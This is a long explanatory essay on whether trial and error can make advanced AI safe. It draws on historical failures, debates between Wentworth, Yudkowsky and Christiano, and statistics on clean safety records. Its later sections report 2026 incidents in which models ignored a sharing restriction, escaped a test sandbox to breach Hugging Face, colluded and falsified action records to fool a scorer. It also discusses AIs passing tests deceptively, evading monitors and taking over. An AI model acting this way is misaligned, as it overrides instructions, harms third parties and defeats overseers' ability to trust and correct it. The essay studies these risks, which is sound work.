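Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The lead made engines run more smoothly, but it also came out of the exhaust and slowly damaged people's brains, especially children's. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay on AI safety, uses leaded petrol as an example of feedback that arrives too late. Nobody could have found the problem by trying out the fuel in a laboratory, because a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale. Selling the fuel to the public in effect became that test.

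People had some warning in 1924, when the lead additive poisoned workers at a New Jersey refinery and killed five of them. But those men had absorbed far larger doses than a driver or pedestrian would, and a committee reporting to the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning the fuel. The industry learned from the deaths to protect its workers, but the deaths did not show what small doses would do to everyone else. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded fuel for cars, stopped in 2021.

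Reactor accidents are easier to notice and explain, but the correction can still come too late. In 1983 engineers testing a new reactor in Soviet Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should reduce the power, could briefly increase it. Nobody corrected this flaw in the other reactors of that type, and three years later it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. Engineers modified the remaining reactors only after that accident. The world has only a few hundred power reactors, of several designs, so serious accidents are rare and the lesson from one design may not apply to another.

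An organism that spreads on its own is the hardest case. In 1957 African honeybees escaped from a breeding project in Brazil after a beekeeper removed the screens that kept the queens in their hives. People knew what went wrong and how to avoid repeating it, but the swarms were already breeding in the wild. Their descendants, which defend their nests much more aggressively than European bees, reached Texas in 1990. A pathogen could be far worse, because it might spread before anyone fell ill and kill the people who would have to respond.

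Bostrom's argument is about survival, the third condition. A society can often take steps to meet the other four. Monitoring helps people notice a failure sooner, and a slow release gives them more time to correct it. But even then they may run out of attempts. If a design needs thirty rounds of correction to become safe but the dangerous exposure comes after ten, trial and error has failed, even though the engineers learned something from every round.

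### Problems that testing does not reveal

Wentworth is mainly interested in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. If companies can align AI by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, he expects humanity to survive. He therefore thinks that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where this method fails.

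Two such cases are well known. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get a dangerous system right on the first try, or an AI might behave well during testing to deceive people. Wentworth's essay mostly discusses more ordinary failures, which he considers more robust.

Iteration can fail because people hide problems when they mean to fix them. For example, a software executive might pay developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers would soon learn to write programs that fail silently. The executive would see fewer errors, but customers would have as many as before, and over time probably more.

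Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same flaw. In RLHF, people judge an AI's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they like more common. That corrects the faults people notice, but it also favours faults they systematically overlook. This can happen even if the AI isn't clever and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

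The ChatGPT update of April 2025 gives this argument some support, because training on users' ratings helped to produce the flattery. But that fault was obvious enough for staff to notice quickly. His argument is stronger for faults that users like and never recognise as faults.

Organisations have always hidden problems. Wentworth argues that this has not already killed everyone because it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century technology. Critics add that a company that hides too many problems usually goes out of business, and its staff and customers move elsewhere. That protection depends on the damage staying within the company, much like Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice.

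Testing can also miss a danger because nobody thinks to ask about it. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that they can build in a garage. It works perfectly, and they share the plans online. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb, which they never thought to ask about. More tests of how well it generates power would not have revealed this.

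They could ask the AI which questions they had missed, but they would still have to judge its answers. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, while another says the mixing is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right. He could follow the recipe himself, but then he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of someone he may have no reason to trust.

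Hiring better experts runs into the same difficulty. People who know little about software cannot reliably tell good programmers from bad ones, so they may not notice that they have hired a bad one and need to find a replacement.

The last problem, which Wentworth takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that some goals are hard to measure. If a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice, they can try different messages and see which ones work. If they want to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, they have no quick way to test whether they have succeeded. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and the statistics look equally good either way. Wentworth considers this the central reason to expect trial and error to fail for alignment. Alignment researchers have to work out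 what they want as well as how to get it, whereas people in most fields already know what they want.

These examples show that trial and error does not repair itself, though people may still be able to repair it in some cases. The executive, for instance, could stop relying on the dashboard and ask the customers.

### The disagreement over partial success

Critics of the essay object that it treats trial and error as something that either works or fails, when it usually works to some degree. If alignment turns out to be moderately difficult, an imperfect method such as RLHF might be just good enough, or its early failures might lead researchers to a better one. Research can also reveal hidden problems, which may then become possible to work on by trial and error. Interpretability researchers, for example, study what happens inside an AI model so that they do not have to judge it only by its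 behaviour.

Wentworth agrees that making hidden problems visible is one of the main ways forward. But he argues that companies will do a great deal of trial and error even without safety research, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs. More research of the same kind would then make a difference only if the problem were slightly too hard for those ordinary efforts, which he thinks is very unlikely. His critics expect a wide range of intermediate cases in which extra research could decide the outcome.

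The example of leaded petrol supports the critics on this point. Ordinary commercial feedback failed for decades because drivers were happy with the fuel. Researchers exposed the harm by measuring lead in children's blood and teeth and comparing it with how the children were doing. If governments had paid for such studies earlier, they might have acted a generation sooner. But this research differed in kind from what the companies were already doing, so the example also fits Wentworth's advice to look where ordinary testing fails.

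*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, considers a harder case, in which an extremely careful team has an AI about as capable as a thousand brilliant people working together. The team has trained the AI, imperfectly, to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Specialists study its internal workings, and the team sets traps to catch it misbehaving. The question is whether the team could gradually correct the remaining flaws.

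The essay's answer is probably not, and it calls the whole plan reckless. As a rough guess, it puts the chance of doom at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception or hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility really is. The chance of avoiding all three is then

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.1125, or about 11%.

This treats the three dangers as independent. If a team that handled one well was more likely to handle the others, the chance of success would be higher, up to 30%. If the list leaves out other serious dangers, the chance would be lower. Either way, the essay disputes Wentworth's certainty that the approach would fail.

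In the discussion after the essay, Wentworth objects that this kind of training can reward an AI only for its visible behaviour. The AI might learn to produce convincing reports of searching its own mind for bad intentions without doing so. The reply compares the AI to a student learning algebra. The student might pass one test by cheating or memorising a few tricks, but each harder and better-supervised test the student passes gives the teacher more reason to think the student understands.

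Wentworth answers that people who rely on indirect signs like these are usually measuring something other than what they think, and would do better to ignore them. That seems too strong as a general rule, since teachers do learn something from algebra exams. But teachers already know the right answers in algebra, and nobody has comparable answers for corrigibility, which is why the reply treats that confusion as the greatest of the three dangers.

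### What a clean record proves

A developer might point out that the technology has already come through many trials without a disaster. How much this proves depends on how many trials there were and how small a risk the developer is claiming. If each trial carries a probability *p* of disaster, and one trial does not affect another, the chance that *n* trials all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each trial carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100 trials without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If many developers each ran 100 such trials, more than a third of them would finish without a catastrophe.

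To reason from the record back to the risk, one can ask how large *p* could be before a perfect record becomes surprising. Statisticians often count a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the risk is below 1% per trial. Supporting a claim that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. The world's airlines make that many flights within a couple of months, but a developer who ran one trial a day would need more than 8,000 years.

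The true risk may be far below the bound, and a developer may have good theoretical reasons to think so, but the record alone cannot confirm it. Three hundred clean trials are compatible with a risk per trial of one in a billion or just under 1%. If the risk is just under 1%, another hundred trials would have about a 63% chance of ending in disaster.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and similar, which is often untrue of these technologies. An AI company changes its model between releases, so a hundred safe releases of older models don't count as a hundred trials of the new one. Even a million ordinary conversations may never include the rare request that would trigger a dangerous fault. A trial also counts as safe only if any damage would have appeared by now, so a driver who felt fine after filling up with leaded petrol 300 times had learned almost nothing about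 whether it was safe.

Other evidence can justify more confidence than the count does. Engineers may understand why a part would break, or they may have tested it under much greater stress than it will meet in use. But then most of the confidence comes from their understanding of the technology, which critics can question.

### Whether survivors underestimate the risk of extinction

Records of natural disasters may also be misleading, because nobody would be here to discover that a past eruption or asteroid had wiped out humanity. In 2002 Bostrom considered it an open question whether this should change estimates of natural risks. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that it makes people systematically underestimate those risks.

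They use the example of a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. It may help to picture 1,000 planets facing these odds. About 500 have no eruption, and their people live on. The other 500 have one, and people survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with anyone to study the rocks, and only 50 of these, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. In general, if the chance of the disaster is P and the chance of surviving it is Q, the share of surviving planets that have had one is

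PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

The real chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times the share the survivors see. This factor is larger for deadlier events. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, wherever the estimates depend largely on Earth's own record. Evidence from elsewhere can reduce the problem. For instance, astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly instead of relying on old craters.

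*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies an earlier version of the model to the asteroid that struck about 65 million years ago. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the kind of mass extinction that allowed humans to evolve. People should therefore expect to find an impact of about that size in their past, so this impact may be a poor guide to what usually hits planets like Earth.

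Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about survivors but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors should expect to find in the rocks if they already know the true chance of an eruption, but real people know what is in the rocks and want to estimate the chance.

Thomas argues that two effects cancel out when survivors estimate the rate of eruptions. Survivors tend to live on planets that have had unusually few eruptions, which suggests that the true rate is higher than the observed one. But their long survival is also evidence that the rate is low. Over a long record, the best estimate is therefore close to the observed rate.

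The planets illustrate why. Suppose half are violent, with a one-in-two chance of an eruption every million years, and half are calm, with a one-in-eleven chance. On both kinds, the inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The people on one planet look back over eleven million years and find exactly one eruption. About 540 of every million violent planets would have survivors with this record, compared with about 38,600 of every million calm ones. These people are therefore roughly 70 times more likely to be on a calm planet, where the true rate matches the one they observe, than on a violent one. The chance of surviving an eruption doesn't affect the comparison because it reduces both numbers by the same factor.

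Thomas reaches the same result with two imaginary people who both know Earth's full history and how deadly its eruptions are. Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if an earlier eruption had been fatal. Jill lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild, and Jack has the same evidence. Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption, but Thomas thinks what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what other evidence they could have had.

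This depends partly on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Trammell works through a simple case in the discussion under Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper. Someone initially thinks that the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be one in two or one in ten, and then survives a year. If there are only two years to consider, the two main theories agree that the person's confidence in the higher risk should fall from 50% to about 36%. Lukas Finnveden points out that with a second inhabited planet the theories give slightly different answers, 38.5% and 35.7%. If the person learned nothing from surviving, the figure would stay at 50%. Trammell can construct a principle with that result but does not think anyone defends it.

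If Thomas is right, the 3/n rule applies to humanity's history. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, which puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000 a year. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, which by itself supports only the claim that the risk of such use is below about 3.7% a year. That bound assumes the risk was the same every year, although the number of weapons and of countries that have them has changed greatly. For a technology that nobody has built yet, *n* is zero and the rule gives no bound.

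## Whether weaker AI systems reveal how stronger ones will fail

Nobody has yet built an AI that could overpower humanity, so there are no trials of one to learn from. But people use weaker AI systems billions of times a day, and developers learn from what goes wrong. Whether iteration suits advanced AI depends largely on whether those lessons apply to much stronger systems.

### The first critical try

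Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks many of the most important lessons from weaker AI systems will not apply to stronger ones. He made the case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that he first published in 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people.

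Yudkowsky argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that is intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Before then, they can learn from weaker systems whose failures people survive, but afterwards a bad enough failure would leave nobody to correct it. He thinks most of the danger comes from this lack of retries, because he doesn't consider alignment impossible. He expects that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, they would learn within a hundred years which ideas worked.

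Those ideas might even be simple. For decades most researchers built neural networks with a fragile function called a sigmoid, until they found that a much simpler function worked better. Yudkowsky expects developers to use similarly fragile alignment methods on the first critical try, because they will not yet have seen the failures that would expose the weakness.

His standard for success is low. He would accept an AI that did something powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a deadly one, as long as it had less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

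Whether a try is critical depends on what the AI can do, regardless of what its developers intend. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that has permission to do dangerous work and one that gets onto the internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself. So the critical try could be a laboratory test. He also doubts that everyone could stop at weak systems, because he expects that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.

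Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a fuller version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review by Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, quotes the book's description of the central difficulty as "navigating the gap between before and after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, the AI could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

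The book compares this with launching space probes, which people can at least replace, and with building nuclear reactors. Reactor physicists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a chain reaction starts to grow out of control. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to become immensely dangerous, so developers might cross the gap without noticing.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but they do not claim to know how. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the method, just as anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them without knowing which moves it will play. But people are confident about Stockfish partly because it has already won so many games. Nobody has seen a superintelligence win anything, so the prediction has to rest on theory and on what weaker systems do.

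Developers might hope to get more than one chance by watching for signs of misalignment and switching the AI off in time. Adler answers that the detection system would then have to work on the first try that matters, though he is torn because it feels as though such a system should add some safety. His uncertainty is reasonable, because a system that has to work the first time can sometimes be tested beforehand. The owner of a smoke alarm, for example, can test it with harmless smoke before there is a real fire. To test their detection system this way, AI developers would need a weak AI that misbehaves in the same way as a strong one would.

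### Why a weak AI might be a poor guide

Someone can accept that there will be a first critical try and still expect to survive it. To conclude that disaster is likely, they must also believe that AIs too weak to cause irreversible harm differ from dangerous ones in ways that make safety methods developed on the weaker AIs fail on the dangerous ones.

Every new AI model differs from the last, so a difference alone is little evidence that the weaker model can't reveal how the stronger one will fail. Aircraft designers learn a great deal from small models in wind tunnels because they have a theory of how to adjust the results for a full-sized wing. AI developers have no comparable theory of how alignment changes as a system becomes more intelligent.

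*AGI Ruin* gives several reasons to expect AI behaviour to change for the worse as systems become stronger. One is that developers have to train an AI to behave well in safe conditions, then rely on the good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, because they cannot let a dangerous AI kill people and then correct it.

Some faults may also appear only once an AI reaches a certain level of ability. An AI cannot deliberately deceive its developers about its goals until it understands that they are judging it. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of alignment problems would appear before this kind of deception and half after. If so, around half the problems would first arise in AIs that might already be deceiving their developers.

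The hardest fault to test for is one that appears only when an AI thinks it could succeed. An AI with harmful goals might cooperate while it expected a rebellion to fail. Developers can stage a false opportunity to see what it does, and Yudkowsky accepts that this could teach them something. But they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce it in the laboratory and find a solution that also worked outside it. He expects that training an AI to pass the staged version would only patch its behaviour, and that the patches would fail in a superintelligence.

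This affects how much a developer can learn from a successful test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company thinks a new AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe AI passes its tests 90% of the time, and an unsafe one that cannot hide its faults passes 10% of the time. If the AI passes, the probability that it is safe rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

Now suppose that a more capable unsafe AI can recognise the tests, and passes 80% of the time. The same result now gives

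(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%.

The company has run the same tests and seen the same result, but has learned almost nothing because the AI can recognise the tests. If the company did not know this, it would still believe the 90% figure.

### What developers can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often goes from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

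Christiano expects people to learn a lot. Researchers can build small models that reproduce alignment failures and measure how far they are from understanding what happens inside an AI. They can also work on theoretical questions that do not require a dangerous system.

He applies the same reasoning to deception. Researchers can study it in advance, in AIs that are not yet good at it. If they never solve it, they will fail regardless of what problems it hides. If they solve it, they can see those problems and work on them. Suppose they have a 40% chance of solving deception and, if they succeed, a 50% chance of solving everything else. Their overall chance of success is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. It would be a mistake to reduce this figure again because deception had hidden the later problems.

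That is a good answer about the chance of success, but developers also have to decide whether to go ahead. They may see clean test results because they have solved deception or because the AI has become better at deceiving them, and they may not be able to tell which from the results alone.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, quite possibly in an abrupt coup. He also accepts that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. He thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the largest questions. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but does not make the science much harder.

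Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about institutions. They answer a question from readers on their website, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, by distinguishing between seeing a warning and being able to act on it. Their example is the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to see the wreck of the *Titanic*. It imploded in 2023, killing all five people on board. US Coast Guard investigators later found that hull sensors had picked up signs of damage the year before, but the company kept diving.

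### How fast ability grows

If AI improves gradually, each new fault will probably appear first in a system only slightly more capable than the ones developers already understand. For example, the first AI that tries to deceive its developers will probably be bad at it. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, developers may skip the stage at which a fault is visible but survivable.

Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in AI capability. He points to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for most of history their desires served that end fairly well. Then a short burst of technological progress gave people contraception, among much else, and many of the conditions that had kept their desires in line with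 reproduction failed at about the same time. Yudkowsky thinks alignment methods could fail together in the same way.

Christiano thinks AI systems will get gradually better at improving AI, with no threshold at which progress suddenly accelerates. Companies constantly train their models to do impressive things, which selects against any model that hides its abilities. A model capable of something catastrophic should therefore come after others that did something slightly less impressive. Developers can also keep training for alignment as ability grows, so their methods never have to work across one large jump in ability from weak systems to strong ones.

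He considers animal breeding a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. If careful breeders had selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks those traits would quite likely have persisted across the present range of human behaviour, and might have failed only far beyond it.

AlphaZero is weak evidence for sudden growth in general intelligence, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself. Since 2022 companies have released many models, most of them modestly better than the one before. This fits Christiano's account better, but neither side can check its prediction on the systems that matter most.

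Gradual growth can also be very fast. Christiano himself expects AI to take years, and possibly only months, to go from having a large impact on the world to having transformed it beyond recognition. If ten important new faults appear one after another over ten months rather than ten years, developers have about a month to deal with each instead of a year. A six-week investigation would then finish after the next fault had appeared.

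A steady rise in ability could still produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that expects to lose a conflict has a reason to wait, but a slightly stronger one may expect to win and so act. Christiano replies that before any AI could overpower humanity with some exotic technology, earlier systems would have either caused a more ordinary catastrophe or greatly advanced human research, including research on alignment.

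### A careful attempt at iteration

Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* examines a favourable version of the gradual case and gives an extremely careful team about an 11% chance of success. Harms argues that the team can start improving its AI before the AI is safe everywhere, because it only has to behave well while they work on it. They can train it in conditions much like those of their own laboratory, and if the training has worked there, the AI should not turn on them halfway through. This is the essay's best answer to the problem of the gap, because the team tries to stay within the conditions where its methods already work.

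The team could test this by isolating a few copies of the AI, slowing them down and placing them in a setting that seems unwatched. If the AI helped with the philosophical question of what corrigibility means, the team could use other software to reword its arguments and remove any manipulative phrasing before sceptical experts read them. A watchful team might also notice a jump in the AI's ability and stop.

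Harms concedes that a large enough jump would break every safeguard, and that tests of this kind would probably fail against a vast superintelligence. Harms also concedes that even a weaker AI might learn to suspect that someone was always watching, and that the team's training examples would contain mistakes however many people checked them. By Harms's own account, the story leaves out politics and commercial competition, and puts one unusually wise person in charge of the AI. Harms claims only that nobody has shown the attempt must fail, and most people would want to know much more than that before trying it.

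### OpenAI's failures in 2026

OpenAI had none of those advantages in the summer of 2026. On 20 July it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, about a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it also misbehaved in ways OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it published its results on a public website after staff had told it to share them only within the company.

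OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a series of actions instead of judging them one at a time. When staff recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious breach of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The company concluded that the episode had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

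Trial and error worked here much as its defenders say it should. OpenAI quickly withdrew the material its model had published, but other people had already seen it and used it in their own work. This did no harm because the material was a better way to train a small language model, but OpenAI could not have recalled something dangerous any more easily.

The next day, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported a much more serious failure, in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's fullest account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been testing how well several models could attack software, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The models escaped from an environment meant to isolate them, then compromised some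 of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

An internal team noticed warning signs in late May. In early July, the people dealing with a related security problem did not recognise the significance of those signs, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and its investigators connected the alarm to the break-in on 20 July, the day the company published its article on the value of iterative deployment.

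OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it used by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes their findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. About 1,200 AI agents that were meant to work separately had cooperated without permission, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Some had falsified records of their actions, apparently to fool the program that scored the test.

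On 7 August OpenAI separately said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, as did much of the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI prioritized bringing safety and alignment work up to that standard. It had also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored.

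### Whether the prototype stage is still safe

A defender of iteration could find this encouraging, because the failures were survivable and OpenAI made real corrections. The attack had also developed from smaller faults. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Christiano's account predicts this kind of early evidence.

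OpenAI also had better safeguards than the ones it used. In a later experiment, it found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI might have stopped the attack if it had run its existing monitors and followed up the signs from May.

But these failures happened during internal use and testing, which are supposed to catch faults before they can hurt anyone outside. A prototype aircraft that crashes on a test flight does not normally damage another company. OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain its models, but learned of the escape only after the victim had discovered the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. If a much more capable AI had escaped in the same way, that test might have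 been the critical try.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, after someone mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic nevertheless argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and said the important thing was for companies to take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

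Cotra is more pessimistic. Compared with known cases of cheating from six months earlier, the attack felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though she did not base this impression on any scale. Her stronger argument is that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Future agents might try harder to hide, and developers then could not count on another warning this clear.

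So far the evidence supports Christiano's claim that weaker systems can reveal important faults. It also supports the fear he shares with Yudkowsky and Soares that people will see a warning and not act on it. It does not establish that OpenAI's corrections will hold for stronger models. An earlier repair failed when the models regained internet access on 8 July, just after OpenAI had rebuilt the system they had been misusing.

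A developer could get better evidence by writing down, before training a new model, which faults it expects, how severe they will be and which safeguards will stop them. If these forecasts improved from one model to the next, they would be good evidence that weaker systems are a useful guide to slightly stronger ones, while repeated surprises would be evidence against it. Cotra had followed the subject closely and read OpenAI's first disclosure, but she was still wrong about five major features of the attack.

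The time it takes to catch a failure also matters. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its models had regained access to the internet. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The case for continuing to iterate would be much stronger if OpenAI met those targets on more capable models and the failures stayed inside the test environment. If outsiders kept finding the failures first, the prototype stage would not be safe.

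Developers could also test their ability to detect faults by planting known ones in a model and seeing whether staff who haven't been told about them can find them. If the detection rate fell as models became more capable, a clean test record would be weaker evidence of safety with each new model. Such tests matter especially for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, including work at Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives or goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning. Planted faults would help show whether it had succeeded, at least for the kinds of deception that researchers already know how to create.

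## Scenario analysis before anything is built

Scenario analysis means systematically constructing possible courses of events to look for dangers and test plans before anything has gone wrong. A developer who writes down the faults to expect before training a model is doing this on a small scale. The method developed in the study of nuclear war, where learning from experience would have been catastrophic.

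### From nuclear war to the oil business

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, spent much of the 1950s working out how a nuclear war might begin, unfold and end. He called these sequences scenarios, a word he borrowed from Hollywood. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he drew up a table of "tragic but distinguishable" results, at a time when many people thought of nuclear war simply as the end of everything. The results ranged from two million American deaths and an economic recovery of about a year to 160 million deaths and a recovery that took a century. Kahn argued that the outcome would depend partly on decisions governments were already making, such as whether to build shelters, and that they could not decide sensibly if they refused to think about the war itself.

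Critics replied that leaders who planned to survive a nuclear war would be more willing to fight one. Kahn had thought about nuclear war more carefully than almost anyone, but his table left out what may be the deadliest effect of such a war, and nobody noticed for two decades. In the early 1980s, scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world.

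In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues adapted the method for the oil company Shell. Oil companies were used to supply growing smoothly with demand. Wack's team looked at the producers' side and saw that some oil-rich governments would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing production. In 1972 the team presented Shell's executives with scenarios in which the oil price rose sharply. Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, and within a few months the price had roughly quadrupled.

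Wack tried to separate what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, he explained, people downstream can be sure of a flood within days, although they cannot know next month's weather. He believed the scenarios helped Shell adapt faster than its rivals. That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from Shell's own planners, and nobody can know how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Wack also admitted that the team's first scenarios had achieved little, because they listed uncertainties without giving managers any basis for acting on them.

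### Working through a decision

Scenario analysts usually start from a decision, because the decision determines which details matter. Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to let a new model work unattended for a week on its research computers.

The team then looks for causes of harm. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques that AI developers could borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In scenario analysis, the team reasons forward from the present. For example, it might imagine giving a model a week to do a hard task and realize that the model could cheat. In the "fishbone" method, the team starts from a disaster and repeatedly asks how it might have come about. If the disaster is that a rival has a copy of the model, one possible cause might be a bribed employee.

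From these causes the team builds several courses of events, including one in which nothing goes wrong, since precautions have a cost in that case too. It looks in each for warning signs and for points where somebody could step in. A model that cheats its way out of its test environment, for instance, would probably probe the network first, and an alert member of staff could stop the run. Finally the team tries its plans against every course of events:

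| What happens | Plan A: no internet access | Plan B: staff review the work after the run |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks out | Harder, unless it finds an unknown way out | Too late |
| An employee copies the model | Little help | No help |
| The model hides a flaw in the company's code | No help | Helps if reviewers can spot the flaw |
| Nothing goes wrong | Slower work | Staff lose several days |

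Neither plan does much about the employee, and only an unusually good reviewer would catch the hidden flaw. The company has learned this without running the model, and might now limit each run to a few hours or restrict who can access the files.

Koessler and Schuett advise companies to combine several techniques, but say that even all of them combined would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI. They also cite a survey of 51 experts, in which 98% agreed at least somewhat that developers of human-level AI should assess the risks before releasing a model, and 94% that they should do so before training it.

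A scenario describes one way things could go, and it can be useful even if it never happens. The bribed employee may not exist, but the company still benefits from knowing that neither of its plans would stop one. A forecast, by contrast, gives the probability of an outcome, and people can check a long series of forecasts against events. People make mistakes when they read a scenario as a forecast, or base a decision on it without asking how likely it is.

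### Separating the story from the odds

*Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write catastrophe stories and separate underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. After each story, decision-makers would combine the estimates with what they know from real events, publish the result and ask for another story.

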